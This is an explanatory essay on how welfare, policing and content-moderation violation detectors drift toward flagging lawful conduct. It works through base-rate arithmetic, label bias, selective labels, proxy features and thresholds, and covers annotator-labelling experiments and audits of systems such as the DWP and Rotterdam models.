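# How learned rule-violation detectors come to flag disapproved but lawful conduct

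## What a violation detector does and what it means for it to drift

A violation detector is a system that scores people, messages or acts for how likely they are to break a stated rule. Welfare agencies use such systems to find fraud, police forces to find crime, schools to find cheating and online platforms to find abuse. The things that raise the score can be quite different from what the rule forbids. Dutch law, for example, obliges people on welfare to report changes in their finances, so a claimant who hides income breaks a rule. Until 2021 the city of Rotterdam used a model to choose which claimants to investigate. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and found that its 315 inputs included the number of days a claimant had had financial problems. Having financial problems breaks no rule, and welfare exists largely to help people who have them.

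Lawful conduct here means conduct that the rule permits, whatever officials, annotators or the public think of it. A detector drifts when its flags move from violations towards lawful conduct that tends to accompany them. This can happen during initial training, or later, as an agency uses the detector and retrains it on the results. Drift is hard to notice partly because the detector may still catch real offenders.

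### From past cases to a flag

Developers build a learned detector from past cases that someone has already reviewed. Each case has a label, the recorded answer ("fraud", "no fraud", "toxic"), and a list of features, such as a person's age and income or the words in a message. A learning algorithm searches for the combinations of features that best separate one label from the other. The resulting model gives each new, unlabelled case a score. The agency sets a threshold, and the system flags cases that score above it, usually for staff to review. For example, according to the legal magazine Counsel, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) trained its Advances Model on past fraudulent claims for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, and staff review the claims that score above the threshold.

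A detector can use features that are not part of the violation. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates a detector of a kind that many US states already use to pick food-aid cases for a second look. Its features are household size, income, deductions, housing costs, the size of the benefit relative to the maximum, and the time since the household's last approval. From these it estimates the probability that a payment is wrong by more than a set tolerance ($56 in fiscal year 2024). The estimate ranks cases for review but does not show where the mistake is, and a case near the top of the list may contain none.

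Chohlas-Wood compares this with a language model that would read the case file and point to a particular discrepancy, such as one between a pay stub and the wages a caseworker typed in. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026), an advocacy report that urges a ban on risk profiling in policing, migration and social security, makes much the same distinction. A mismatch between what an employer and a taxpayer report is a fact about that taxpayer, whereas a risk score is an inference from how similar people have behaved. But a document check cannot find income from a job that the applicant never mentioned, a limit that Chohlas-Wood builds into the simulation. When concealment leaves no trace in the file, as often happens, the household's traits are most of what an agency has to go on, which is a large part of the appeal of scoring them.

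Some detectors are fixed formulas rather than learned models. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes one that was used as a risk profile for student grants. It added a factor for age and distance from the parents' home to a further factor for age, then multiplied the sum by 1.2 for students on the lowest vocational courses and by 1.0 for those in higher professional education. Age, course and address are all lawful, so a fixed formula can score lawful conduct too. But anyone who obtains the formula can see which weights were chosen, whereas in a learned detector the same weighting can come from the data without anyone having decided on it.

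### Base rates and two ways of counting false alarms

Suppose that 10,000 people receive a benefit and 500 of them break its rules. A detector sorts them as follows.

| | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the rule | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Broke no rule | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,250 | 8,750 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of the population that committed the violation, here 500 of 10,000, or 5%. The false positive rate is the share of rule-abiding people whom the detector flags, here 950 of 9,500, or 10%. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged people who broke no rule, here 950 of 1,250, or 76%. An agency that quotes the 10% and a critic who quotes the 76% can both be right, because the two rates count the same 950 people as shares of different groups.

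The two rates differ because far more people follow the rules than break them. The detector flags 60% of violators and 10% of everyone else, so its likelihood ratio is 6, meaning a violator is six times as likely to be flagged. Multiplying this ratio by the odds of violation in the population gives the odds that a flag is correct: 6 × (5/95), or about 0.32, which is a probability of 24%. In a population with a base rate of 1%, the same detector's false discovery rate rises to 94%, and at a base rate of 20% it falls to 40%.

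*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) does this calculation for COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores US defendants for their risk of reoffending. With a likelihood ratio of 4.3, 47% of flags for violent reoffending are correct at the 17.3% base rate in the data, and the paper projects 18% at a base rate of 5% and 8% at 2%. COMPAS predicts future conduct and a fraud detector looks for past conduct, but the arithmetic is the same. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) uses a base rate of zero, so every flag is false by construction. It builds a screening system from census records of 30,162 people, treats all of them as innocent, and flags anyone who matches enough of fifteen ordinary traits, including self-employment, part-time work and a graduate degree.

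For the same reason, a detector can beat chance and still be wrong in most of its flags. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* reports that the model is around three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as a randomised control group, judged by human decision-makers' conclusions in each case. If 5% of a population had broken a rule, a detector that found violators at three times the rate of random selection would still place 85% of its flags on people who had broken no rule.

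### Error, unequal error and drift

A detector can have a high false discovery rate without having drifted. The 950 people in the example might have little in common, in which case the detector is making the kind of errors that any detector makes with incomplete information.

Suppose the 9,500 rule-abiding people are 1,900 migrants and 7,600 others, and that 380 of the false alarms fall on migrants and 570 on the rest. The overall false positive rate is still 10%, but it is 20% for migrants and 7.5% for everyone else, a difference called unequal error. For COMPAS, a real system, *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* gives false positive rates for violent reoffending of 14.2% among Black defendants and 4.9% among white defendants.

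Drift concerns what the score responds to. Suppose that most of the 950 are people in long-standing debt who have reported all their income, and that paying off the debt would lower their scores even if their reporting stayed the same. The detector then scores debt as if it were concealment. Amnesty International describes a version of this problem in anomaly detection. A bank compares a card payment with the cardholder's own habits and can call to check, whereas a benefits agency using similar methods compares a household with an administrative norm for the population, so unusual families or living arrangements stand out.

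Unequal error and drift often occur together, but either can exist without the other. If migrants and non-migrants are in debt equally often, a detector that scores people on debt may have the same false positive rate for both groups, and an audit of error rates by origin would not reveal the drift. A system that matches names across registers may give no weight to lawful conduct but still make more errors in some communities because it confuses people with common surnames.

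Almost every feature is lawful taken alone, but some still carry information about violations. People in debt may hide income more often than others do, which would explain why an algorithm picks up debt as a feature. But being in debt is not the same as hiding income, and a score based on debt alone cannot separate debtors who report everything from those who don't. Drift is therefore a matter of degree, and a detector that has drifted somewhat can still do better than chance.

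### What a gap in flags can and cannot prove

Public argument about detectors tends to begin with a gap in flag rates. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, for instance, reports that the Advances Model was more likely to refer non-UK nationals than UK nationals. Drift could produce such a gap, but so could a difference in how often the two groups break the rule. The invented detector described earlier flags 60% of violations and 10% of lawful cases. If 15% of one group and 5% of another break the rule, it flags 17.5% of the first group and 12.5% of the second, although its error rates are the same for both.

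Lighthouse Reports concedes this about its own comparisons between groups, and adds that recorded fraud may be higher in a group because its members commit more of it or because investigators looked there more often. Agency records consist largely of selective labels, which exist only for cases that somebody chose to investigate, and we could not tell from any number of them which explanation is right.

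Random checks help because chance decides who gets checked. For its 2026 estimates, the DWP had specially trained staff review 13,043 randomly selected claims, about 0.05% of those in payment on the benefits it measured. The DWP's *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026) points out that such a sample includes both detected and undetected fraud and error, whereas investigations reflect only the cases that somebody identified and selected. Comparing a detector's flags with such results would show whether the people it flags break the rule more often.

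An auditor with access to the model can also score the same person twice, changing only a lawful feature such as language skill, and see whether the score changes. Outsiders without access can sometimes do nearly as well by submitting pairs of cases that differ in one lawful respect. These tests show whether the score responds to the feature itself or to something that accompanies it. They don't show whether violations also vary with the feature. The random check tests that, so the strongest case for drift uses both kinds of evidence.

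Amnesty International objects to treating random samples as ground truth. It argues that random selection removes the bias in who gets checked, but not the social and institutional biases in what officials count and how they record it. The need for caution is hard to dispute, and the DWP's procedure illustrates the problem. A reviewer's suspicion of intent is enough to classify an overpayment as fraud, and when a claimant fails to send evidence and the claim ends, the DWP assumes fraud in its statistics. The objection is weaker as an argument against random checks, because records from selected cases have the same biases and selection bias too.

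### Mistakes, fraud and house rules

Whether conduct is lawful depends on which rule the detector is supposed to enforce, and agencies are not always clear about this. DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) sorts overpayments into fraud, where there is evidence or suspicion of intent; claimant error, where the claimant gave wrong or incomplete information but there is no evidence or suspicion of intent; and official error, where the authorities were at fault. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) estimates these at £6.8 billion, £2.0 billion and £1.1 billion respectively for 2025–26. The DWP counts some overpayments as claimant error because the claimant failed to declare income from other benefits, but the auditor would call these official error because the department could see that income in its own records.

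The headline figures also exclude overpayments of Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, where the DWP would not reasonably expect the claimant to have known to report a change. These came to £1,030 million, compared with £660 million for all the overpayments on that benefit that it did count.

A claimant who forgets to report a pay rise has broken a reporting rule but has not committed fraud. A detector of incorrect payments that flags this claimant is working as intended. If the agency presents the same detector as a fraud detector, it is flagging conduct that is not fraud in law, because the detector has been mislabelled. Amnesty International holds that authorities often use mistakes as a proxy for fraud because intent is so hard to establish. Rotterdam's "fraud" label covered both deliberate and accidental breaches. The outcome in Chohlas-Wood's simulation is even broader,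 since it includes caseworkers' errors, but it is accurately labelled as payment error and does not imply that anyone committed fraud.

An online platform may ban speech that the law allows, such as insults or nudity. A classifier that removes an insult is then enforcing the platform's rule, whether or not the rule is a good one. Drift begins when the classifier removes what the platform's own rules permit, such as a friendly message in a dialect that annotators tended to read as rude. Critics of a strict policy and critics of a drifting classifier may object to the same deleted post, but fixing the first problem means changing the rule, while fixing the second means repairing the detector.

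### Kinds of evidence

Theory can show that drift follows from certain assumptions about labels and features, but not that any agency's data meet those assumptions. Drift can enter through labelling, so labelling experiments test whether people mark lawful conduct as a violation, and under what instructions. Tests that give a classifier matched texts or recordings show what its score responds to, but usually not what happens to anyone as a result. Finding that out requires audits of deployed systems, and how much an audit can prove depends on whether the agency releases only the flags, the outcomes of its checks as well, or the model itself.

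In a feedback loop, a detector's flags determine where people look, and what they find becomes the next training data. Simulations can follow this loop over many more rounds than a field study could, but their results depend on what their designers assumed about crime and reporting. Official inquiries can draw on internal documents and testimony. They are good at establishing what officials did and how it harmed people, but it is harder to tell from them how much of the harm came from the detector and how much from the rules and officials around it. A field trial tests a detector on live cases alongside an agency's ordinary practice. It is the most direct way to find out whether a redesigned detector does better, though one trial covers only one design in one place.

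## Theory: how a detector learns to score lawful conduct

An agency looking for rule-breakers wants to know P(violation | features), the probability that a person with certain features has broken the rule. Because it doesn't know who has committed violations, it has to train its model on labels, which exist only for people somebody checked. The model therefore estimates a different quantity, P(label | features, case was investigated). A detector can estimate this quantity perfectly and still rank lawful conduct near the top.

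*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies two terms from the social sciences to computer systems. A construct is something one wants to measure but cannot observe, such as a person's risk of reoffending. Its operationalization is the observable quantity used in its place. The documentation of COMPAS, a US risk tool, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. This definition counts false arrests and misses crimes that lead to no arrest. Comparing COMPAS with another tool trained on arrests would probably not expose the mismatch, because both tools would share it.

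### A label wider than the rule

Suppose a benefits agency wants to find intentional fraud but trains its model on a label that covers any overpayment. Fraud is equally common among claimants with steady and irregular incomes, but irregular earners make more honest mistakes because they have more changes to report.

| | Steady income | Irregular income |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional fraud | 1% | 1% |
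| Honest error | 4% | 14% |
| Any overpayment (the label) | 5% | 15% |

The model gives irregular earners three times the score of steady earners, although they commit fraud no more often. Checking the results against the same label, overpayments, would seem to confirm the ranking, because investigators would find about 150 overpayments among 1,000 irregular earners and 50 among 1,000 steady earners. But each group of 1,000 includes about 10 people who committed fraud. An overpayment is therefore weaker evidence of fraud among irregular earners, where one in 15 is fraudulent, than among steady earners, where one in five is.

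The ranking suits recovering money but not finding fraud. Coston (2026) reports in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* that the DWP used inaccuracy in a claim, intentional or not, as its proxy for fraud, although Counsel describes the Advances Model's training data as past fraudulent claims. Rotterdam's label was similarly broad. Such labels are used partly because establishing intent in a benefits case could take years and require court proceedings, as Amnesty International notes. On online platforms, the labels come from annotators, whose answers can depend on how the question is worded.

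Anomaly detection doesn't need labels, but it does need a definition of normal. Officials at the Danish benefits agency told Amnesty International in 2024 that they would treat an address with "far too many residents" for its size as an indicator of fraud. Migrant families in Denmark live in multigenerational households more often than other families do. A detector built on this indicator measures how rare a living arrangement is, and the agency would have to test separately whether rarity is related to fraud.

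### Labels that exist only where someone looked

The labelled cases are also not a fair sample. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues, uses the example of bail. If a judge detains a defendant, the court never learns whether that defendant would have failed to return, so judges' past decisions determine which outcomes anyone can study.

Suppose two groups, A and B, each have 10,000 people, and 5% of each group have broken the rule. In A, investigators act only on tips, so they look into 100 people and catch 40. In B, they check 1,000 people regardless of suspicion and catch 50. A model trained on these results, with each person's group but no record of the tips, will learn a violation rate of 40% for A and 5% for B. It will give every member of A the same high score. If the agency then flags 1,000 members of A, it will find about 50 violators, as many as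 it would find by picking 1,000 people at random from both groups.

Bayes' rule shows where the 40% comes from:

P(violation | group, investigated) = P(violation | group) × P(investigated | violation, group) / P(investigated | group)

In A, investigators reached 8% of the violators (40 of 500) but only 1% of the group, so the violation rate among the people they reached was 40%, eight times the true rate of 5%. In B, they reached 10% of the violators and 10% of the group, so the rate stayed at 5%. The 40% measures how good the tips were, but the model applies it to every member of A.

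In some records, everyone who was never investigated counts as having done nothing wrong. Arrest data work this way, because a person the police never caught has no arrest. In the example, the label rate would then be 40 in 10,000 for A and 50 in 10,000 for B. So the same investigations can make A look eight times as risky as B or slightly less risky, depending on how the agency treats people it never investigated.

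Recording the tips would not help here. Everyone investigated in A had a tip against them and nobody in B did, so no algorithm could separate the effect of a tip from the effect of belonging to A. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out two assumptions that let an analyst correct for selection. One is that, among people with the same recorded features, the choice of whom to investigate is unrelated to who broke the rule. The other, called overlap, is that every kind of person has some chance of investigation. The first assumption fails if the tips are unrecorded, but recording them violates the second, because people in A without a tip had no chance of investigation.

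When investigators have information that the model lacks, the paper offers only partial identification, meaning that the data narrow the answer to a range, which can be very wide. The records for A alone are consistent with any violation rate from 0.4%, if the 40 people caught are the only violators, to 99.4%, if the 60 people cleared are the only ones who followed the rule. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) adds that standard corrections for sample selection often fail even when the investigators had no such extra information. These corrections typically give more weight to the kinds of case that investigators rarely chose, which is impossible for kinds they never chose.

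Selection does less damage when it depends only on recorded information. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, study insurers who use a model to decide which claims to investigate. They prove that an insurer who selects claims using only past observations can update the model with the same formula as if the claims had been chosen at random. But the formula cannot make up for missing data on claims that nobody investigates. In their simulations, always investigating the highest-scoring claims could leave the model with the wrong weights however long it ran, which is one way a feedback loop can begin. They propose drawing claims at random, with a higher chance for higher scores, and in the simulations this appeared to recover the right weights. The general conditions for success remain a conjecture.

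Evaluation has the same weakness as training. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new system come from the decision process the system is meant to improve. If an agency tested the model on old investigations it had set aside, it would find violations in 40% of the cases from A and 5% of those from B, just as the model predicted. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (2023) describes the same limit in medical diagnosis and suggests re-examining a subset of records in detail or, where that isn't enough, running a dedicated experiment.

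### Shortcuts and proxies

Drift can arise even when every label is correct. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia well in X-rays from the hospitals that supplied its training data, but surprisingly badly in X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and this let it predict pneumonia reasonably well because the disease was more common at some hospitals than at others. The paper calls such a rule a shortcut. It works on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically.

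The researchers also trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same layout, but it did no better than guessing when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned their positions. Shape and position fit the training labels equally well, so a test with the same layout could not have shown which one the network was using.

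A fraud detector has a similar problem if most people who concealed income in the training data were also in debt. The algorithm uses whatever features separate the labels, and it has no information about which of them is illegal. Testing it on old cases the agency set aside won't expose the problem, because debt and concealment occur together in those cases too. Collecting more records from the same source won't remove it either.

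Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut by its failure on new data, but a detector that scores debt could pass many robustness tests as long as debt and concealment stay correlated.

A common remedy is to delete the feature that people object to, such as gender or nationality, but other features may act as proxies for it. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, measured how much this matters in seven standard datasets. They withheld the sensitive attribute from their models and switched some training labels from good outcomes to bad ones for members of the disadvantaged group. They left the test labels unchanged.

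In a dataset that records who earns more than $50,000, the features other than gender predict gender with an AUC of 0.93. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) With the original labels, the model recognised high-earning men 8 percentage points more often than high-earning women. The gap grew to 21 points when the researchers relabelled a fifth of the high-earning women as low earners, and to 55 when they relabelled all of them. In the COMPAS data, where the other features predict race less well (AUC 0.69), biased labels did not significantly change the gap between racial groups. Biased labels therefore did most harm where other features were strong proxies for gender or race. The researchers introduced these errors themselves, so the results don't show how often real labels are this biased.

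Proxies can also be hard to spot. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026), an employee of the lending company Upstart, imagines a yes-or-no feature that is "no" for everyone outside a group and "yes" for some of its members. The feature's overall correlation with the group may be weak, but anyone with a "yes" is certain to be a member. A flexible model can treat the members with a "yes" differently. Sharma's test therefore looks for the range of values that is most informative about group membership instead of averaging over all values.

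### A target chosen because it was easy to predict

The developers' choice of what to predict can create a gap before training begins. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes an audit of a national child-welfare model in an unnamed Latin American country. Eticas, an algorithm-auditing organisation, carried out the audit in 2019 and 2020, but the institutions that commissioned the report never published it. The model uses data on 3.9 million children, with 280 variables from seven administrative sources, and helps produce monthly priority lists for local childhood offices in pilot municipalities. It is meant to find children who need support, so a high score is not an accusation of rule-breaking, but its target has the same problem as a fraud detector's.

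The model predicts whether a child will enter a protection programme that separates the child from the family, although its outputs are described to users as the child's risk of vulnerability. The audit found that this outcome was chosen because the model could predict it better than the other candidates, not because it came closest to a violation of the child's rights. Many children suffer severe violations without entering such a programme, because the programmes lack capacity, a judge decides otherwise or the case never reaches the agency. The model therefore gives high scores to children who resemble those in past caseloads, and it may miss children whom the state has overlooked.

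Scores rose as parents' education and municipal income fell, and the auditors concluded that the model worked in practice as a poverty detector. Children with a relative who had passed through the child protection agency were almost nine times as likely as others to get a high-risk prediction. Indigenous children had higher predicted risk than non-indigenous children, even though the developers had deliberately left out indigenous status. The developers had also excluded 16- and 17-year-olds from training and testing, yet the system scores them every month.

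The evidence about the target is stronger than the evidence about poverty. Eticas had publicly warned of a poverty detector when the government announced the system, so it already had a view on the question. The disparities it reports are also differences in predictions, not in errors. Poor children may really be separated from their families more often, so the model could be predicting separation correctly, though it would still be a bad guide to which children's rights are at risk.

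### How a threshold turns a weak correlation into an accusation

In the overpayment example, steady earners score 5% and irregular earners score 15%. Most people in both groups receive the right amount, but a threshold of 10% flags every irregular earner and no steady earner. Of the people flagged, 85% have no overpayment and 99% have committed no fraud.

Real models use many features, so the division is rarely this clean, but thresholds still magnify small differences. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, with averages half a standard deviation apart. A threshold two standard deviations above the lower average flags 2.3% of the lower-scoring group and 6.7% of the higher-scoring group, a ratio of about three. Raising the threshold to three standard deviations reduces those shares to 0.13% and 0.62%, but the ratio rises to nearly five. An agency that raises its threshold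 to be cautious may therefore produce fewer false alarms but concentrate them more on one group.

Many agencies have staff for only a limited number of checks, so they set the threshold by rank, which flags the same share of people however rare the violation is. The child-welfare system suggests alerts for children in the top 5% of estimated risk, while only about 3 in 1,000 enter a separation programme. Its developers reported an AUC of 0.94. At the alert threshold, the model detected 73% of the children who were separated. These figures imply that 100,000 children would produce 5,000 alerts, about 220 of them for children who are separated and the remaining 96% for children who are not. That many false alerts may be tolerable if an alert leads to an offer of help, but the same threshold would be much harder to defend if a fraud team used it to decide whose payments to stop.

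### When a correlated feature is a legitimate clue

Defenders of risk scoring can reply that all statistical inference relies on correlated features. If debt is correlated with concealment, an agency that ignores debt will check more honest people for every violator it finds. This seems right up to a point. Jacobs and Wallach accept that a measure of one thing may correlate with another to the extent that the two things are related. Lenders likewise use credit scores, which Sharma notes clearly differ between demographic groups.

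But the reply holds only if the feature is correlated with the violation, and agencies usually know only that it is correlated with the label. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that the two correlations can have opposite signs. Take two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed area. If the area itself has little effect on behaviour, the person who lives there has probably committed fewer offences, because it takes fewer to build up the same record there. Yet that person is more likely to be arrested again. Adding the neighbourhood to the model therefore improves its predictions of arrest but worsens its predictions of crime.

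They show mathematically that developers should leave a feature out if, after accounting for the other features, its correlation with the true outcome is zero or has the opposite sign to its correlation with the label. This result holds when the model's prediction is linear in the feature. If the label differs from the truth only by random, independent noise, adding features generally helps, as the usual advice says.

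Applying this to crime requires assumptions, because nobody observes all offending. The researchers used 25,918 real felony arrest cases from a US county but had to simulate who went on to offend, and whether knowing the neighbourhood improved predictions depended on the assumptions in that simulation. Health data allowed a firmer test. They trained two models to predict patients' future medical costs, one on current health alone and the other also on past costs and demographic details. If used to choose patients for a care programme, the model with less information would have enrolled more of those who had at least three chronic diseases the following year, whatever the programme's size.

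So the reply holds when the feature still predicts the violation itself after accounting for the other features, and when the evidence comes from cases not selected on suspicion. In the invented examples, irregular income is a legitimate clue to overpayment but not to fraud, and membership of group A is a clue to neither. To find out whether the reply holds for debt, an agency would have to run random checks and separate fraud from error in the results. Even if it does, debt would justify a check and not a penalty, since many debtors report everything.

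Coston proposes a statistical test for part of this. It checks whether a model predicts the legitimate outcomes better than an illegitimate one, meaning something it should not be predicting, such as race, after calibrating its scores separately for each. A correlation with the illegitimate outcome is not a failure by itself. Coston applied the test to a model that predicted law students' first-year grades from admission test scores and undergraduate grades. The model passed for gender but not for race, and Coston treats not passing as inconclusive.

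The test has a serious limitation for fraud because it compares prediction losses, which are low for any very rare or very common outcome, even if the score carries no information about it. In the law school data, 93% of the students are white, so a constant guess of 93% already has a low loss for race. Fraud is rare, so a worthless fraud score could pass a comparison with something as common as debt. An agency would first need to compare each loss with the loss from a constant guess.

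## Experiments on how people label violations

Labels can cover more than a rule does, even when their designers copy the rule word for word. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of labelling the same pictures and comments. One group of people said whether certain features were present. Another group read a rule banning those features and said whether each item broke it. Logically, the results should match, but the first group's answers led to more items being counted as violations, and models trained on those answers also found more violations.

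### Two questions about the same dog

The researchers invented four codes, modelled on real ones. An item breaks a code if it has any of three features. The gap in the last column is the share of people whose factual answers implied a violation, minus the share who said the rule was broken.

| Code | Banned features | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Office or school dress code | High skin exposure; text or images on clothes; short shorts or skirt | Under 8 points |
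| Forum guidelines | Negative remarks about sensitive personal characteristics; threats; obscene language | Under 8 points |
| School meal policy | High sugar; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Apartment pet code | Large dog; not well groomed; appears aggressive | 15 to 20 points |

Each code had 2,000 items, and 20 people answered each version of the question for every item. The participants were 3,373 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and nobody answered both versions for the same code. The factual group answered questions about three features without seeing the code, and the researchers counted a "yes" to any of them as a violation. The other group read the code, gave a verdict and then ticked the features that justified it.

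The average gap, regardless of direction, was about 10 points for clothes and comments and 20 for meals and dogs. Zewe's MIT News article, *Study: AI models fail to reproduce human judgements about rule violations*, gives a range from 8% for the dress code to 20% for the dogs.

As an example with invented counts, suppose 20 people answer the factual questions about a photo of a shaggy, medium-sized dog. Seven call the dog large and another five call it badly groomed, so 12 of the 20 answers imply a violation. Of the 20 people who read the pet code, eight say the dog breaks it. The first training set therefore has 12 violation labels and eight non-violation labels for this photo, while the second has eight violation labels and 12 non-violation labels. A network that learns the first set well will score a similar dog at about 0.6, and one that learns the second well will score it at about 0.4.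 With a threshold of 0.5, only the first network flags the dog.

The researchers trained real networks in this way and tested them on new items, using the verdicts of people who had read the rule as the correct answers. In all four settings, the models trained on factual labels were less accurate and had higher false positive rates. The loss of accuracy was as large as that from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the training data. For the forum comments, switching a small language model from factual labels to verdicts raised accuracy by 5.5%, while replacing it with a larger model raised accuracy by only 2.1%.

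Part of this result is true by construction, because verdicts were used to train one model and to score both. A "false positive" here means a disagreement with people who applied the rule. A landlord could object that a dog is large regardless of what follows from calling it large, and that the lenient group failed to enforce the code. This objection would be stronger if the codes were precise, but the pet code doesn't say how big "large" is. It is therefore hard to see what would settle a borderline case other than how people apply the word when they know what depends on it.

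### Why the factual question was harsher

This result is counterintuitive because asking annotators only for facts seems like a way to keep their opinions out of the data. Some developers might choose this approach for that reason.

One possible explanation is that mistakes add up across features. If people wrongly tick each feature 5% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, about 14% of answers about a blameless item will contain at least one tick. This can't be the whole explanation, because the factual group also reported 11 of the 12 individual features more often than the group judging the rule.

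Another possible explanation is that the factual group lacked context, since an outfit can look revealing for an office but not for a party. Balagopalan and colleagues asked a third group the factual questions after telling them the setting, for example that the clothes were for an office or school. This group's answers still differed from the verdicts of people who had read the rule, and for meals and dogs they didn't differ significantly from the original factual group's answers. Asking whether an item complied with the code, instead of whether it violated it, also made no significant difference. Neither did asking for the features before the verdict.

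The remaining explanation is that people give the benefit of the doubt when they know they are judging a violation. The researchers suggest that people try harder to avoid false accusations than factual mistakes because a wrong verdict may harm someone, while a factual mistake only misdescribes the world. This fits the finding that the gap between the two groups' labels was generally widest on contested items. Under the meal policy, the two groups gave significantly different labels to 38% of all items, and to 63% of the items on which members of the factual group disagreed most with each other. Balagopalan told Zewe that the team had not explicitly tested the cause, so this explanation is still a hypothesis.

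These results are evidence against the view that detectors become harsh only because prejudiced people labelled the data. The gap was largest for meals and dogs, where prejudice against a social group could have little effect. An agency that had screened its annotators for prejudice could still get too many violations if it asked them the wrong question. Prejudice may well add to the problem, and other experiments have changed annotators' answers by telling them a writer's likely dialect. The comment data give only a preliminary hint of unequal effects. The factual model predicted more violations than the other model by 13.5 points for comments that mentioned men and 14.6 points for those that mentioned women.

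The extra flags also differ from those of a detector that scores debt as concealment. They fall on dogs that are nearly too large and comments that are nearly obscene. This detector uses the right concept but draws its boundary too widely, so it wrongly flags people whose conduct is close to breaking the rule.

It is unclear how often developers make this mistake. The researchers found that factual labels were used for Perspective, a widely used toxicity scorer, and for systems that police construction-site clothing and online exams. They strongly suspect that the practice is standard but say that developers disclose too little to prove it. Labels for welfare fraud usually come from officials who were applying the rule when they decided the case, so the gap between facts and verdicts is a smaller worry there, although the officials' judgements can be subjective in other ways.

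### When violations become rare

Annotators' standards can also shift while they work. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) asked Harvard students to judge long series of items without telling them whether their answers were right. In the first of seven studies, 21 students saw 1,000 dots ranging from purple to blue and said whether each was blue. For some students, half the dots came from the blue end throughout. For the others, that share fell in steps from 50% to 6% after the first 200 dots. By the end, the second group called more of the in-between dots blue than it had at the start, while the first group had barely changed.

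Warning the students that blue dots would become rarer did not remove the effect, and neither did asking them to be consistent and offering $10 to the five most consistent. When blue dots became more common instead, the students' idea of blue narrowed.

The effect also appeared in judgements closer to rule enforcement. In one study, 48 students judged 800 computer-generated faces. As threatening faces fell from 50% to 6% of those shown, the students began to call milder faces threats. In another, 84 students acted as members of a research ethics board and ruled on 240 short proposals. As the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from 33% to 4%, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones. A typical ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching but tell them it relieves itching.

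If annotators behave the same way, a successful detector could cause its own drift. As clear violations became rare, annotators would start to label milder conduct as violations, and the agency would retrain the detector on those labels. This is an inference, since Levari and colleagues studied people's judgements, not the training of detectors. Later experiments suggest that this shift in judgement depends heavily on whether people find out when they are wrong.

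In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021), 51 people judged whether dots were blue, with and without feedback after each answer, as the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%. Their idea of blue widened without feedback, as before, but narrowed with it. The researchers suggest that people who see only their own answers notice that they rarely say "yes" and compensate, while those who see their mistakes notice that many are false alarms and become more cautious.

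Experiments with medical images have given weaker results. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, the widening without feedback was too small to be statistically significant. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, asked experts and novices to identify blast cells, abnormal white blood cells that are often a sign of leukaemia. With feedback, both groups became more reluctant to report blast cells as the cells became rarer, while without feedback their responses changed little or not at all. They conclude from a review of earlier work that widening is robust when people have no feedback, don't know how common the target is and have no clear standard to apply, but that it is otherwise weaker and less consistent than the opposite effect.

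The experiment closest to real annotation work had a similar result. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, ran a field experiment with 290 people on a commercial platform for labelling medical images. Blast cells made up 20% of the images that needed labels. Participants saw these mixed with images whose answers were already known, which the platform used for feedback and prizes. Blast cells made up either 20% or 50% of the images with known answers.

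When blast cells were rare in both streams, individual annotators missed roughly 35% to 40% of them and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of normal cells. More balanced feedback reduced the misses but increased the false alarms. The researchers then combined the yes-or-no answers into crowd labels, which missed 28% of blast cells when the feedback contained few of them. Networks trained on those labels missed 24%, so rare positives led to a detector that flagged too few cells rather than too many.

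Mixing in known answers is a common form of quality control, so this result may apply to much commercial annotation. It applies less well to people who seldom learn the truth about a case. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals checking identity documents, notes that constant feedback would be impossible in their real work, because screeners are needed only when the truth is unknown. A standard is probably most likely to widen on a content moderation team that applies a vague term such as "toxic", gets little feedback and doesn't know how common real violations are.

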